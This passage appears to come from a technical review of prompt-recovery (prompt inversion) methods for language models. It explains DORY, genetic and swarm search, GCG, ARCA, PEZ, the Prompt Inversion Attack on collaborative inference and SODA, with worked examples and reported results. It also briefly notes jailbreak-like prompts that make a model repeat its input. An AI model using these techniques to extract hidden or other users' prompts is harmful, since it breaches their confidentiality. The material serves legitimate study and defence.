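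uᵢ = −log p(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

The service has already calculated this probability, so the searcher doesn't need to know the hidden prompt x. A token with a probability of 0.9 has an uncertainty of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.2 has an uncertainty of about 1.6.

Across three target models, output tokens that also appeared in the prompt had 40% to 61% lower uncertainty than those that didn't. This makes sense, since a model that has just read a question about honey will give the word "honey" a high probability. Gao and colleagues use this pattern in a four-step recovery method called DORY.

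The proposer first drafts the prompt, guided by a few examples of outputs and their prompts. It then picks a key sentence from the target output. The tokens in that sentence whose uncertainty is below the average for the whole output form the hint, a list of words that the hidden prompt probably contained. Next, the target model answers the draft, and the searcher extracts a hint from this new output in the same way. Words in the draft's hint that are missing from the original hint count as noise. Finally, the proposer rewrites the prompt using the target output, the draft, the original hint and the noise.

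Suppose the hidden prompt is *Explain how bees make honey*, and the key sentence of the output is *Bees make honey by drying nectar*. The average uncertainty of the output is 0.5. *Bees*, *make*, *honey* and *by* are below it, while *drying* and *nectar* are above it, so the first four words form the hint. The draft is *What do bees do with nectar?*, and the low-uncertainty words in its output are *bees* and *nectar*. Since *nectar* isn't in the original hint, it is noise. The proposer now has good reason to drop it and might write *How do bees make honey?*

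Low uncertainty is an imperfect sign that a word came from the prompt. In this example, *by* got into the hint only because it is predictable in that position. Similarly, the target model may choose "data" by chance, after which "analytics" is almost certain, although the prompt mentioned neither. Five separate answers would probably show that this topic was incidental, but the probabilities from a single answer might not.

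Gao and colleagues used BLEU-1, a form of BLEU that counts single words, to compare DORY with a proposer that saw five examples but no hint or noise. Most of DORY's gain came from the hint. On simple instructions from the Alpaca collection, with GPT-3.5 as the target, the score was 28.4 with the examples alone, 40.9 with the hint added, and 43.2 with both the hint and the noise. On maths questions drawn from arXiv, the three scores were 23.9, 45.2 and 49.2.

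The gain looks smaller on other measures. On the Alpaca prompts, similarity of meaning fell slightly, from 78.9 with examples alone to 78.6 with the full method, as did a measure based on the longest shared sequence of words. BLEU-1 penalises surplus words, so the clues may mainly have shortened the guesses instead of bringing them closer in meaning. On the maths questions, though, similarity of meaning rose from 81.9 to 85.2.

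Uncertainty can also help a searcher judge how far to trust a guess. The target model's average uncertainty per output token had a correlation of between −0.74 and −0.83 with recovery performance on the three target models, so prompts were easier to recover when it was lower. Total uncertainty was much less reliable because it grows with the length of the output, and for GPT-3.5 its correlation with performance was almost zero.

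DORY needs no training, but it requires example pairs and the log probability of each output token. Someone who has only the text has to use methods like Li and Klabjan's.

### Stronger proposers

The best-documented results for these methods come from models now several generations old, mainly GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. Gao and colleagues could not afford to test GPT-4 and left open how DORY would perform with more advanced models. No published work from 2026 appears to have tested whether stronger models, or reasoning models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, propose better prompts. The most similar method from that year, by Nando Tezoh and colleagues, also takes its first guess from a language model but revises it at random.

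*StyleRec* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides some older evidence on step-by-step reasoning. It studied instructions for rewriting a sentence in one of 33 styles, such as an optimistic tone or the manner of a grandfather. The searcher sees the sentence before and after rewriting, but not the instruction. The study tested several ways of asking Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for the instruction, including one that had the model compare the tone and style of the two sentences, identify the changes, and consider their purpose before answering. Giving the model a single worked example, or training it on the task, produced better results. But these are small models without special training in reasoning, so the result is a poor guide to what a current reasoning model would do.

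Better reasoning would probably help most with the revision step, where the proposer must identify how two sets of texts differ and infer which instruction would remove the difference. But better reasoning can't supply information missing from the output. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, *The notion that wine has health benefits is not universally accepted* becomes *Wine's health benefits are a topic of debate*. The hidden instruction was to use an informal tone, but an instruction to shorten the sentence would explain the change at least as well.

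## Genetic and swarm search without gradients

Older population search methods keep hundreds of candidate prompts at once, alter them partly at random, and use scores to identify improvements. They lack a language model's knowledge of what people tend to ask. The main test of these methods on hidden prompts is in *Was it Slander?* (2024), where Skapars and colleagues also described TriviaLLM. They preferred these methods to gradient-based ones, which they believed scale poorly to prompts of arbitrary length.

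The search scored each candidate prompt x′ by P(y | x′), the likelihood of the target output y. The goal was to learn whether searching for weak inversions, which make the target output at least as probable as the original prompt did, would also find original prompts.

The likelihood is tiny for most candidates. With GPT-2 as the target model and *Your face is ugly* as the target output, a direct request for an insult had a score that rounded to 0.000, and *Your face is pretty.* scored about 0.000006. The search produced a jumble of word fragments, including *You'refaced degener because*, that scored 0.391.

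### The genetic algorithm

The genetic algorithm treats a candidate as a list of tokens of any length. Skapars and colleagues kept a population of 1,000 and used the simplest loop in DEAP, a Python library for evolutionary computation. According to DEAP's *Algorithms*, each generation goes as follows:

1. Select 1,000 parents, favouring high scores. The same candidate can be a parent several times.
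2. Exchange tokens between some pairs of parents (crossover).
3. Change some tokens at random (mutation).
4. Score the new candidates and replace the whole old population with them.

Selection works by tournament, which DEAP's *Evolutionary Tools* defines as drawing a random group and keeping its best member. With groups of 15, about 79% of winners come from the top tenth of the population, and about one in 33,000 comes from the bottom half. Good candidates therefore spread fast, but the population can soon consist of closely related candidates.

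Crossover swaps two parents' tokens at each position with a probability of 0.3. Suppose the parents are *Name two egg dishes* and *Suggest some quick dinners*, with one token per word. Swapping the second and fourth tokens gives *Name some egg dinners* and *Suggest two quick dishes*.

Each token then has a 10% chance of mutating, in one of four equally likely ways. *Name some egg dinners* might become:

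- *Name some Legion dinners*, if a random token replaces *egg*
- *Name some Legion egg dinners*, if a random token goes in before *egg*
- *Name some dinners*, if *egg* disappears
- *egg some Name dinners*, if *egg* changes places with another token

The random tokens come from the whole vocabulary, so mutation rarely produces a particular word. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the chance that replacement puts the correct token in a given position is at best 0.1 × ¼ × 1/50,257, or about one in two million. Li and Klabjan's proposer could take a likely word from the output. *PromptEvolver* (2026), which recovers prompts for image generators, also keeps the evolutionary loop but searches in natural language.

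### The swarm

Particle swarm optimization moves points, called particles, through a numerical space. Skapars and colleagues used 500 particles, each a sentence embedding with 512 dimensions. A small move should change the sentence's meaning only a little.

DEAP's *Particle Swarm Optimization Basics* gives the order of each update: compute the particle's new speed, cap it, then move the particle. In each dimension, the new speed is

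v ← v + u₁(b − z) + u₂(g − z)

where z is the particle's position, b is the best position it has visited, g is the best position that any particle has visited, and u₁ and u₂ are random numbers between 0 and 2. Suppose z = 0.1, v = 0.2, b = 0.3 and g = −0.4, and the random numbers are 1 and 0.5. The new speed is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.25 = 0.15, which is within the cap of 0.5, so the particle moves to 0.25.

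A decoder has to turn every particle into words after every move, because the target model can only score text, not a point in embedding space. The study used a small autoencoder, a model that compresses text into an embedding and then tries to rebuild the text. Lee warns in *Bottleneck T5* that this family of models was trained on Wikipedia and may do worse on conversational text, which includes most chatbot prompts. In Lee's demonstration, a larger version of the model rebuilt *Hi there! My name is Linus* as *I'm named after Linus*.

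The decoder also samples its words, so the same point can produce a different text and score each time. A particle may move towards a position that scored well only because of a text the decoder never produces again.

### Scoring the beginning of the output first

Both methods have to score tens of thousands of candidates. Progressive search makes this cheaper by scoring early candidates on only the first few tokens of the target output. If the output has m tokens and the search runs for T iterations, iteration t uses the tokens up to number

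i = min(⌊mt/T⌋ + 1, m)

If the output is *Your face is ugly*, treated as four tokens, and the search runs for 100 iterations, it scores candidates on *Your* through iteration 24, on *Your face* through iteration 49, on *Your face is* through iteration 74, and on the whole sentence after that. Each place in the population then requires 253 token probabilities instead of 400. For a long output, the reduction approaches half.

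Progressive search may also help the algorithm distinguish partial matches from complete failures. The full score is a product of token probabilities, so one token with a probability of zero makes the whole score zero. This can easily happen because Skapars and colleagues limited the target models to the 300 most likely tokens at each step. Under the full objective, a candidate that fits the first three words but gives the fourth a probability of zero scores no better than one that fits nothing. With a shorter target, the search can keep the partial match. However, a candidate selected for the first word may be a poor basis for the rest.

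### Results from random starts

The test prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For the main experiments, Skapars and colleagues chose 30 English prompts. Each was the first message of a conversation, had fewer than 15 tokens, and received a non-toxic reply of fewer than 100 tokens. They ran every search three times.

Both searches started from random tokens and ran for 350 minutes. The genetic algorithm raised the share of weak inversions from 13% to 33% with the full objective and from 18% to 42% with the progressive one. The swarm raised it from 11% to 27% with the full objective and from 9% to 31% with the progressive one.

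The starting figure of 13% is surprisingly high. For about four of the 30 prompts, at least one of the random strings already made the output as probable as the real prompt did. The progressive version of the genetic algorithm began with a lead, so its advantage is smaller than the gap in final scores. It gained 24 points, compared with 20 for the other version, and its scores had standard errors of about 5 points.

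Progressive search let the genetic algorithm test more candidates in the same time, about 96,000 instead of 73,000. The swarm gained less, going from 42,000 to 46,000, probably because decoding a particle takes as long for a short target as for a long one.

No search recovered an original prompt exactly.

### Better starting points

The starting population mattered more than the choice of algorithm. In a second experiment, Skapars and colleagues ran both methods for 200 minutes with the full objective, using nine kinds of starting population. Each cell gives the average before and after the search.

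| Starting candidates | Genetic: weak inversion (%) | Genetic: BLEU | Genetic: token F1 | Swarm: weak inversion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 13 → 31 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 11 → 27 |
| Unrelated tweets | 16 → 31 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 3 | 16 → 27 |
| Unrelated text by the target model | 17 → 33 | 0 → 0 | 6 → 4 | 23 → 34 |
| Text by the target model on the output's theme | 58 → 82 | 5 → 4 | 24 → 25 | 42 → 44 |
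| Copy of the output | 86 → 99 | 12 → 10 | 40 → 37 | 63 → 63 |
| Output with synonyms | 46 → 63 | 4 → 3 | 30 → 28 | 63 → 66 |
| Paraphrases of the output | 67 → 73 | 6 → 6 | 25 → 24 | 83 → 83 |
| One guess by a trained inverter | 53 → 69 | 15 → 14 | 38 → 35 | 61 → 64 |
| Many guesses by a trained inverter | 72 → 83 | 19 → 15 | 41 → 40 | 73 → 73 |

Starting the search from readable text worked hardly better than starting from random tokens unless the text was about the right subject. Some of the other differences are unreliable. For example, the genetic algorithm's results when it started from synonyms and paraphrases have standard errors of 17 to 25 points.

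The swarm made clear progress only when it started from unrelated text, where almost any change could help. Its decoder seems to have damaged better starting texts. An exact copy of the output had a token F1 of 40 against the original prompts, but encoding and decoding it reduced the score to 11 before the search began.

### Prompts that contain their own answer

The 99% for copies of the output is mostly an artefact of the objective. A language model is quite likely to repeat a sentence it has just been given, so copying the output into the prompt beat the real prompt 86% of the time without any search.

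Skapars and colleagues read the candidates that the search produced from these copies and found most of the target output still there, surrounded by often unintelligible text. They suspect that this text works like a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's usual behaviour) and pushes the model to repeat its input. Such a prompt does little to help TriviaLLM's developer find out whether an ordinary quiz question could have led to an insult, because it only shows that the model can repeat one.

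Banning candidates that share words with the output would be a crude remedy, because it would also rule out many correct guesses. The copies' token F1 of 40 shows that the original prompts share many words with the outputs too.

### Search that makes a good guess worse

The other failure came when the search started with guesses from a trained inverter, the text-based model that Morris and colleagues had built as a baseline. Of all the starting candidates, these guesses were the closest to the original prompts. The inverter had an unfair advantage because its training data included prompts from Chatbot Arena, but it still recovered none exactly.

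The genetic algorithm then made the guesses better at producing the output but slightly less like the original prompts. When it started from many guesses, weak inversion rose from 72% to 83%, while BLEU fell from 19 to 15, token F1 from 41 to 40 and cosine similarity from 88 to 87. All three similarity measures also fell when it started from a single guess.

A search that uses random mutation is likely to end on a prompt worded differently from the original. Changing a correct word removes it, and changing a wrong word almost never produces the right one. The search keeps any change that makes the output more probable, and the score gives no extra credit for matching the original wording.

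Skapars and colleagues conclude that weak inversion is a poor stand-in for exact recovery. They see a mild correlation between the two, since sampling many guesses from the inverter instead of one improved both. But improving a candidate's weak inversion score did not bring it closer to the original prompt.

### How much the test can show

Two problems could explain the lack of exact recoveries, and the results show evidence of both. The first is that the search was too weak to meet its own objective when it started from random tokens, failing to reach even weak inversion for most prompts. The second is that meeting the objective did not recover the original prompt. The search met it almost every time when it started from copies of the output, but still found no original prompts. More computing time would help only with the first problem.

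Skapars and colleagues also tried a longer run of the genetic algorithm, giving it 2,400 minutes on 50 prompts of up to 64 tokens, with both GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat as targets. They compared random starts and the full objective with inverter guesses and progressive search. The algorithm kept finding weak inversions, more slowly after about 500 minutes, but never recovered a prompt exactly.

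Zero successes in 50 attempts is enough to rule out frequent success, but the sample is too small to rule out occasional success. A method that recovered 5% of such prompts would still miss all 50 about 8% of the time.

A more serious weakness is that the target models apparently didn't write the target outputs. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) reports that the conversations took place from April to June 2023 and that Llama 2 joined the site in July. GPT-2 was four years old and not built for chat, so it is unlikely to have been among the 20 chatbots in the data. Skapars and colleagues required only that the target model give each output a probability above zero.

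A prompt that drew a reply from one chatbot may make the same reply very improbable for another. This lowers the threshold for weak inversion, which may be why random strings sometimes met it. It also makes exact recovery harder, because the original prompt need not stand out from other candidates. Testing on outputs that the target models had written themselves could have given lower rates of weak inversion and a fairer chance of finding the original prompt.

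Skapars and colleagues (2025) list genetic and swarm search among the methods that have not been effective at exact recovery, and use gradients instead.

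## Gradient-guided token swaps

The genetic algorithm chooses mutations without estimating their effect, so they almost never put the right token in the right place. A searcher who has the target model's weights can use the gradient to estimate how much the objective would change if any token in the candidate prompt were replaced with any other token in the vocabulary. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) and Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent (ARCA) both work this way. Both are general optimizers, so prompt recovery can use them with the likelihood objective or any other objective that has a gradient.

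### Estimating every swap at once

A token can't change by a small amount, but a language model first converts each token into an embedding, which here means the list of numbers the model itself assigns to that token. The calculations after that step are smooth, so the searcher can compute how the objective L would change if the embedding at one position changed slightly.

Let e_a be the embedding of the current token a, e_b the embedding of a possible replacement b, and g the gradient of L with respect to the embedding at that position. If the search is trying to lower L, it looks for swaps with a large negative value of

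L(b) − L(a) ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The formula is a first-order approximation, which assumes that the slope of L stays the same from a to b.

Computing g at every position takes one forward pass, which runs the model on the prompt to calculate L, and one backward pass, which works back through that calculation to find the gradients. Directly testing every single-token swap in a ten-token GPT-2 prompt would take about 500,000 forward passes.

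The same estimate is often written with one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector has one entry per vocabulary token, with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the rest. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains that looking up a token's embedding is equivalent to multiplying its one-hot vector by the embedding table. Unlike a lookup, the multiplication has a gradient with respect to the one-hot vector. Entry b of that gradient is e_b · g, which is enough to rank the replacements because e_a · g is the same for all of them.

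### A vocabulary of four tokens

Suppose the vocabulary contains only *rice*, *egg*, *soup* and *dinner*. The hidden prompt is *egg dinner*, and the current candidate is *rice dinner*. Each embedding has two numbers, x and y. With the second token fixed, the loss for the first is

L = (x − 1)² + (y − 1)²

A real searcher has no such formula and has to run the model to find each loss. *Rice* has the embedding (0, 0), so its loss is 2 and the gradient there is (−2, −2). The table compares the estimates with the true values.

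| Replacement for *rice* | Embedding | Estimated change | Actual change | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *soup* | (3, 0) | −6 | +3 | 5 |
| *egg* | (1, 1) | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| *dinner* | (−1, −1) | +4 | +6 | 8 |

The estimate ranks *soup* first and implies a loss of −4, but a sum of squares can't be negative. Moving from *rice* towards *soup* lowers the loss at first, but *soup* lies well beyond the point where the loss starts to rise again.

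Accepting the top-ranked swap without checking it would make the prompt worse. Running the model on the top two swaps gives losses of 5 and 0, so the search chooses *egg*. Ranking by gradient avoids only one forward pass here, the one for *dinner*, but with a real vocabulary it avoids tens of thousands.

### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the estimate for text classifiers, mainly character-level ones, and used it to find the character whose replacement would change the classifier's loss most. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used gradients to write fill-in-the-blank prompts that test what a model has learned. It shortlists the k most promising tokens for a position and runs the model once with each. Ranking the whole vocabulary takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, so most of the computation goes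 into testing the shortlisted tokens.

GCG extends the shortlist to every position in the prompt. *GlitchMiner* (2024) points out that the approximation is most accurate for tokens whose embeddings are close to the current token's, and that AutoPrompt and GCG make up for its errors by testing large batches.

### One iteration of GCG

The searcher chooses a prompt length and fills it with starting tokens. Each iteration then goes as follows:

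1. Run the model on the current prompt, calculate the loss and find the gradients at every position.
2. For each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative gradient entries.
3. Make a batch of new candidates, each of which replaces one token at a random position with a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every new candidate and keep the one with the lowest loss.

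*TROPT* (2026), a software framework for this kind of search, lists the original settings as 20 tokens, a shortlist of 256 swaps per position, 512 candidates per iteration and 500 iterations. The shortlists contain 5,120 swaps in total, and each iteration tests at most a tenth of them.

Drawing at random from the shortlist makes sense because the ranking within it is poor. Cardoso and colleagues checked this while using GCG to find text that activates particular internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The swaps that improved the score were spread almost evenly over the gradient ranking, though the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. The gradient also gave some useful tokens too low a rank, mostly punctuation and formatting. If the same is true in prompt recovery, GCG may be slow to find a missing question mark or line break.

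Implementations differ in what they do when no candidate improves on the current prompt. Melamed and colleagues' version replaces the current prompt with the best new candidate even if its loss is higher, while Skapars and colleagues accept only improvements. Accepting a worse prompt may help the search escape a local minimum, but it requires keeping a separate record of the best prompt so far.

The search can reach dead ends because each iteration changes only one token. If the hidden prompt asks for hotels in New York and the candidate asks for hotels in San Francisco, the search has to pass through *New Francisco* or *San York*, either of which may score worse than the current candidate. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt, the runs often ended with quite different scores, which they attribute to such local minima.

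GCG also can't change the prompt's length. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used a variant of GCG to find ten-token prompts that made a model produce a given continuation. They could then delete at least one token from 73% of these prompts without changing the continuation. They suggest that the spare tokens only filled out the required length. When the goal is to recover the original prompt, such tokens are errors, and optimizing the score doesn't remove them.

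Some token sequences can't come from typed text. GCG might place *egg* next to *s*, but if the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) has a single token for *eggs*, it will never produce that pair. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) uses GCG to find a prefix that makes a model return facts that someone has edited out of it, and allows only token sequences that stay the same when converted to text and back. The same rule would suit prompt recovery when the hidden prompt was typed, since it would exclude only wrong answers.

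### How ARCA differs

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduces ARCA, which works through the prompt one position at a time. At each position, ARCA tries several random tokens, calculates the gradient for each, and ranks the vocabulary by the average. It then runs the model with each of the top k tokens in that position and chooses the best.

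In the four-token example, suppose ARCA draws each token once. The gradients are (−2, −2) at *rice*, (0, 0) at *egg*, (4, −2) at *soup* and (−4, −4) at *dinner*, so their average is (−0.5, −2). Its dot product with each token's embedding is −2.5 for *egg*, −1.5 for *soup*, 0 for *rice* and 2.5 for *dinner*. *Egg* now ranks first because the ranking no longer depends only on the slope at *rice*. Fewer or different draws might put another token first.

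Jones and colleagues suspect that averaging makes the estimate less noisy and more accurate across the whole vocabulary. They tested this by searching for prompts of two to eight tokens that would make a GPT-2 model produce a given phrase under greedy decoding. For three-token phrases, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time and AutoPrompt 29%, excluding phrases for which no method ever found a prompt. For the names of US senators, ARCA succeeded 72% of the time and AutoPrompt 58%. Because the phrase was fixed in advance, the averaging accounts for ARCA's advantage.

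Any prompt that produced the phrase counted as a success, since there was no original prompt to find. Jones and colleagues also banned prompts that shared tokens with the phrase, to prevent copying.

### GCG against a language model's guess

Melamed and colleagues compared GCG with GPT-4's guesses on 100 instructions from the Alpaca collection. For each instruction, they sampled 100 texts from Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model. They showed GPT-4 the texts, asked for five short prompts that could have produced them, and picked one at random. They also ran GCG twice, once from arbitrary tokens (a cold start) and once from a GPT-4 guess (a warm start). In each comparison, the prompt with the lower KL divergence from the original counted as better.

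Cold-start GCG beat GPT-4's guess on 54% of the prompts and lost on 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 100 prompts. Warm-start GCG beat GPT-4's guess on 92%.

The 92% is less impressive than it looks because GCG optimized an estimate of the same divergence that decided the winner, and it started from an unoptimized guess. Comparing the two GCG runs is more informative because they had the same objective and differed mainly in their starting point. The warm start won on 90% of the prompts.

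The near tie between GPT-4 and cold-start GCG is also weak evidence about how well language models can search, because GPT-4 had no chance to test or revise its guesses. Even picking the best-scoring of its five suggestions would probably have helped. For the hidden prompt *Give 5 examples of common family values*, three of the suggestions had divergences of 9.0, 16.6 and 16.9 nats. Scoring all five takes far less computation than running GCG.

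Melamed and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether GCG moved the wording of GPT-4's guesses closer to the original prompt or further from it. The genetic algorithm moved the wording of the trained inverter's guesses further away.

### Why a warm start helps

GCG has trouble finding the subject of a prompt from random tokens, because several words may have to be right before any of them helps much. A language model can work out the subject in one step, but it can't calculate how well the prompt's wording fits the target model's probabilities, as GCG can for each token.

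The family values prompt shows how GPT-4 and GCG can work together. GPT-4's guess, *Can you share examples of widely accepted family values?*, had the right subject but left out the number of examples. Starting from this guess, GCG found a string that included *Five examples* and *common*, which cut the divergence from 9.0 nats to 2.2. From a cold start, GCG only got the divergence down to 12.3 nats.

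The warm start matters even more when the prompt contains a long, specific phrase. One hidden prompt was a request for the meaning of *I see not the waves but the hand of God*. GPT-4 included the whole line in its guess, which had a divergence of only 1.2 nats, and GCG couldn't improve on it. The cold start ended at 36.8 nats. It had to assemble the line token by token with a fixed number of tokens.

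Starting GCG from a poor guess may work no better than starting from random tokens. For the hidden prompt *I started eating healthier*, GPT-4 suggested a request to explain how someone had improved their eating habits, which had a divergence of 41.8 nats. GCG reduced this to 23.9, while the cold start from random tokens reached 23.8.

Starting from readable text on an unrelated subject should help less. In Cardoso and colleagues' experiment, a prompt written by a language model led to better results than a string of random tokens in 62% of cases. This figure may overstate the benefit, because they used only one starting prompt of each kind, the best and the worst of six in an earlier test.

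Cardoso and colleagues' own method, ADAPT, also uses a language model during the search. It chooses swaps with the gradient in about half of its rounds and with the model's next-token predictions in the other half. It builds its starting prompts from likely continuations and keeps several separate groups of candidates. ADAPT activated the chosen feature more strongly than GCG for 70% of 486 features. Finding text that activates a feature is a different task from recovering a prompt, but GCG tends to get stuck in both.

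### Fluency and a smaller vocabulary

Melamed and colleagues tried two ways of making the garbled warm-start results more readable. One was the fluency penalty. GCG beat GPT-4's guess on 81% of prompts with the penalty, compared with 92% without it.

The other was to remove about 15,000 of the model's 32,000 tokens, leaving those that appeared in a collection of English text. The results contained fewer odd characters. The smaller vocabulary did better than the full one on 56% of prompts, but the improvement in divergence was not statistically significant.

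These comparisons are noisy because the versions didn't always start from the same GPT-4 guess. For the family values prompt, the plain version started at 9.0 nats and the other two at nearly 17.

Cardoso and colleagues also tested whether a fluency penalty, which discourages gibberish, would keep GCG out of local minima. Stronger penalties led to lower scores. At the one strength they tested with human raters, the penalty didn't make the prompts noticeably easier to interpret.

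### The cost of checking

Skapars and colleagues ran both GCG and ARCA for up to 700 rounds with 700 candidates in each, stopping early if the loss reached zero. A full run takes about 490,000 forward passes for one hidden prompt. GCG needs only one gradient calculation per round, so it spends almost all of its computing time checking candidates. ARCA averaged ten gradients per round, which adds only about 7,000 passes over a full run.

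The amount of computation grows with the number of outputs used to score each candidate. With 100 texts per prompt, as in Melamed and colleagues' experiment, a batch of 512 candidates requires 51,200 likelihood calculations per iteration. Scoring each batch on a smaller sample of the texts would reduce this number, but risks choosing a swap that suits only that sample.

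## Gradient descent on relaxed prompts

GCG has to check its swaps because the gradient poorly predicts the effect of replacing one token with another. Relaxation avoids these swaps by letting each position in the candidate prompt hold a blend of tokens. The search can then move in small steps, whose effects the gradient predicts well, and choose real tokens later.

### From tokens to mixtures

Skapars and colleagues give every token in the vocabulary a score at every position of the prompt. If zᵢⱼ is the score of token j at position i, its share of the mixture at that position is

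wᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢₖ/τ)

This is the softmax again, applied to the prompt instead of the output, with τ as the temperature, so the shares at each position add up to 1. The searcher multiplies each token's embedding by its share, adds up the results, and feeds this blended embedding into the model in place of a real token's. The rest of the model works as usual, so a backward pass gives the gradient of the objective with respect to every score. Gradient descent then adjusts all the scores at once. At the end, the searcher takes the token with the highest score at each position.

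This example uses the four-token vocabulary from the GCG example, but the hidden prompt is now *rice dinner*. The second token is again fixed. The loss for the first token is L = x² + y², which is zero at *rice*. The search starts with equal shares and takes one step of gradient descent, with the temperature and the learning rate (which scales each step) both set to 1.

| Token | Embedding | Loss if chosen | Share at start | Share after one step |
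|---|---|---|---|---|
| *rice* | (0, 0) | 0 | 25% | 29% |
| *egg* | (1, 1) | 2 | 25% | 20% |
| *soup* | (3, 0) | 9 | 25% | 9% |
| *dinner* | (−1, −1) | 2 | 25% | 42% |

The blended embedding moves from (0.75, 0) to about (0.06, −0.22), and the loss falls from 0.56 to 0.05. But the mixture's top token is *dinner*, which has a loss of 2 on its own. *Dinner* gained the most because it lies on the opposite side of *rice* from *soup*, so it cancels *soup*'s effect on the blend.

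### A good mixture can be a bad prompt

More steps don't necessarily solve this problem. A mixture of half *egg* and half *dinner* has the embedding (0, 0), the same as *rice*. Its loss and gradient are both zero, so gradient descent stops there, although neither token is correct.

Real models allow even more such mixtures. In TinyStories-33M, the small model that Skapars and colleagues mostly used, each position has 50,257 shares, but the blended embedding has only 768 numbers. Many different mixtures therefore produce the same embedding, and the objective has the same value for all of them. A blend can also match the target output without being close to any real token, because the model was never trained on the points between token embeddings.

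Researchers who tune models with optimized vectors have found the same gap. They call these vectors soft prompts, and call prompts made of real tokens hard prompts. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which replacing each vector of a well-trained soft prompt with the nearest token made the prompt perform much worse.

### Searching the embeddings directly

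The simplest continuous search optimizes the input vectors directly, without the softmax or the scores. It starts with a random vector at each position, adjusts the vectors by gradient descent until the model's output matches the target, and then replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding. Nothing keeps the vectors near token embeddings during the search, so the final replacement may change the output completely.

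*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) still postpones the choice of tokens in this way. It optimizes a vector and rounds it to a real token only once, at the end of the inner loop. But it starts from the model's last-layer hidden states, which contain much more information than the output text.

Another approach is to round to the nearest tokens after every step. Suppose the search for *rice* is at *dinner*, (−1, −1), where the gradient of the loss is (−2, −2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the next step leads to (−0.8, −0.8). The nearest token is still *dinner*, so rounding puts the search back where it started, and the same happens at every later step. A higher learning rate would move the search off *dinner*, but might also carry it past the right token.

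### PEZ

Wen and colleagues' method, PEZ, keeps two versions of the prompt, one made of continuous vectors and one made of the real tokens nearest to them. Each step has three parts:

1. Find the token nearest to each continuous vector.
2. Run the model on these real tokens and calculate the gradient there.
3. Use that gradient to move the continuous vectors.

In the example, the first step again moves the continuous vector to (−0.8, −0.8), but this time it stays there. The nearest token is still *dinner*, so the gradient is (−2, −2) again, and the next two steps lead to (−0.6, −0.6) and (−0.4, −0.4). The nearest token is now *rice*, so the small steps have added up to a change of token, and the search never calculated a gradient at a meaningless blend.

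The idea comes from training neural networks whose weights can take only a few values, such as −1 and 1. Optimizers for these networks keep a continuous copy of each weight, and Wen and colleagues report that this consistently gives higher accuracy than rounding the weights after every step.

They first used PEZ to find prompts for images. PEZ minimized one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the picture, both computed by CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into embeddings. They then gave the prompt to the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce similar pictures. For one picture, PEZ found a prompt that mixed gibberish with the words "milkyway" and "campfire", which named the picture's two main elements.

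Eight-token prompts from PEZ produced pictures with an average similarity of 0.697 to the originals on one large image collection. A tool that combined a captioning model with a bank of over 100,000 phrases scored 0.707 with prompts of about 77 tokens. Soft prompts of eight vectors scored only 0.408, even though Stable Diffusion used the same CLIP text encoder as the search. These scores measure how well a prompt reproduces a picture's content, not whether it matches a prompt that someone wrote.

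### The Prompt Inversion Attack

In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a penalty to keep the vectors near those of real tokens. They studied systems in which several people's computers each run some of a large model's layers and pass their activations, the numbers those layers calculate, to the next computer. A dishonest participant can record the activations that arrive and search for the prompt that produced them.

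In the first stage, the search changes the embedding vectors directly and lowers

‖F(v) − A‖² + λ Σᵢ minₜ ‖vᵢ − E(t)‖²

Here v is the list of vectors, F(v) the activations they produce, A the recorded activations, and E(t) the embedding of token t. The first term measures the mismatch between F(v) and A. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that adds up the squared distance from each vector to its nearest token embedding. After each step, the search clips every number in each vector to the range found in the model's embedding table.

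The second stage chooses tokens from left to right. At each position, it collects the ten tokens nearest to the optimized vector and ten likely next tokens from a separate language model. It runs each candidate through the layers and keeps the one whose activation at that position is closest to the recorded one. This works well because the activation at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point. If the earlier tokens are right, the searcher can identify the next one without knowing the rest of the prompt. Trying the whole vocabulary at each position would recover the prompt perfectly, but the shortlist keeps the amount of computation manageable.

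Qu and colleagues tested both stages on 150 airline reviews, using activations from 60 layers of Llama-65B. Simple optimization followed by rounding to the nearest tokens recovered 38.5% of tokens. Adding only the penalty and clipping raised this to 54.9%, and adding only the left-to-right choice of tokens raised it to 65.1%. Adding both raised it to 88.4%.

The second stage loses most of its benefit when the searcher has only the model's output, because the output doesn't provide a separate target for each position. Skapars and colleagues adapted the attack to use output logits and included it as a baseline for their own method.

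### SODA, line by line

SODA, short for Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam, returns to softmax mixtures and changes how the search moves through them. Its settings vary by model. For Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Skapars and colleagues use a temperature of 0.05, a learning rate γ of 0.03, and the other values below. The search goes as follows:

1. Set every score to zero, so that each position holds an equal mixture of the whole vocabulary.
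2. Run the model on the mixtures, calculate the objective, and find its gradient g with respect to the scores.
3. Update two running averages for each score: m ← 0.9m + 0.1g, and v ← 0.995v + 0.005g².
4. Change each score by −γm/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
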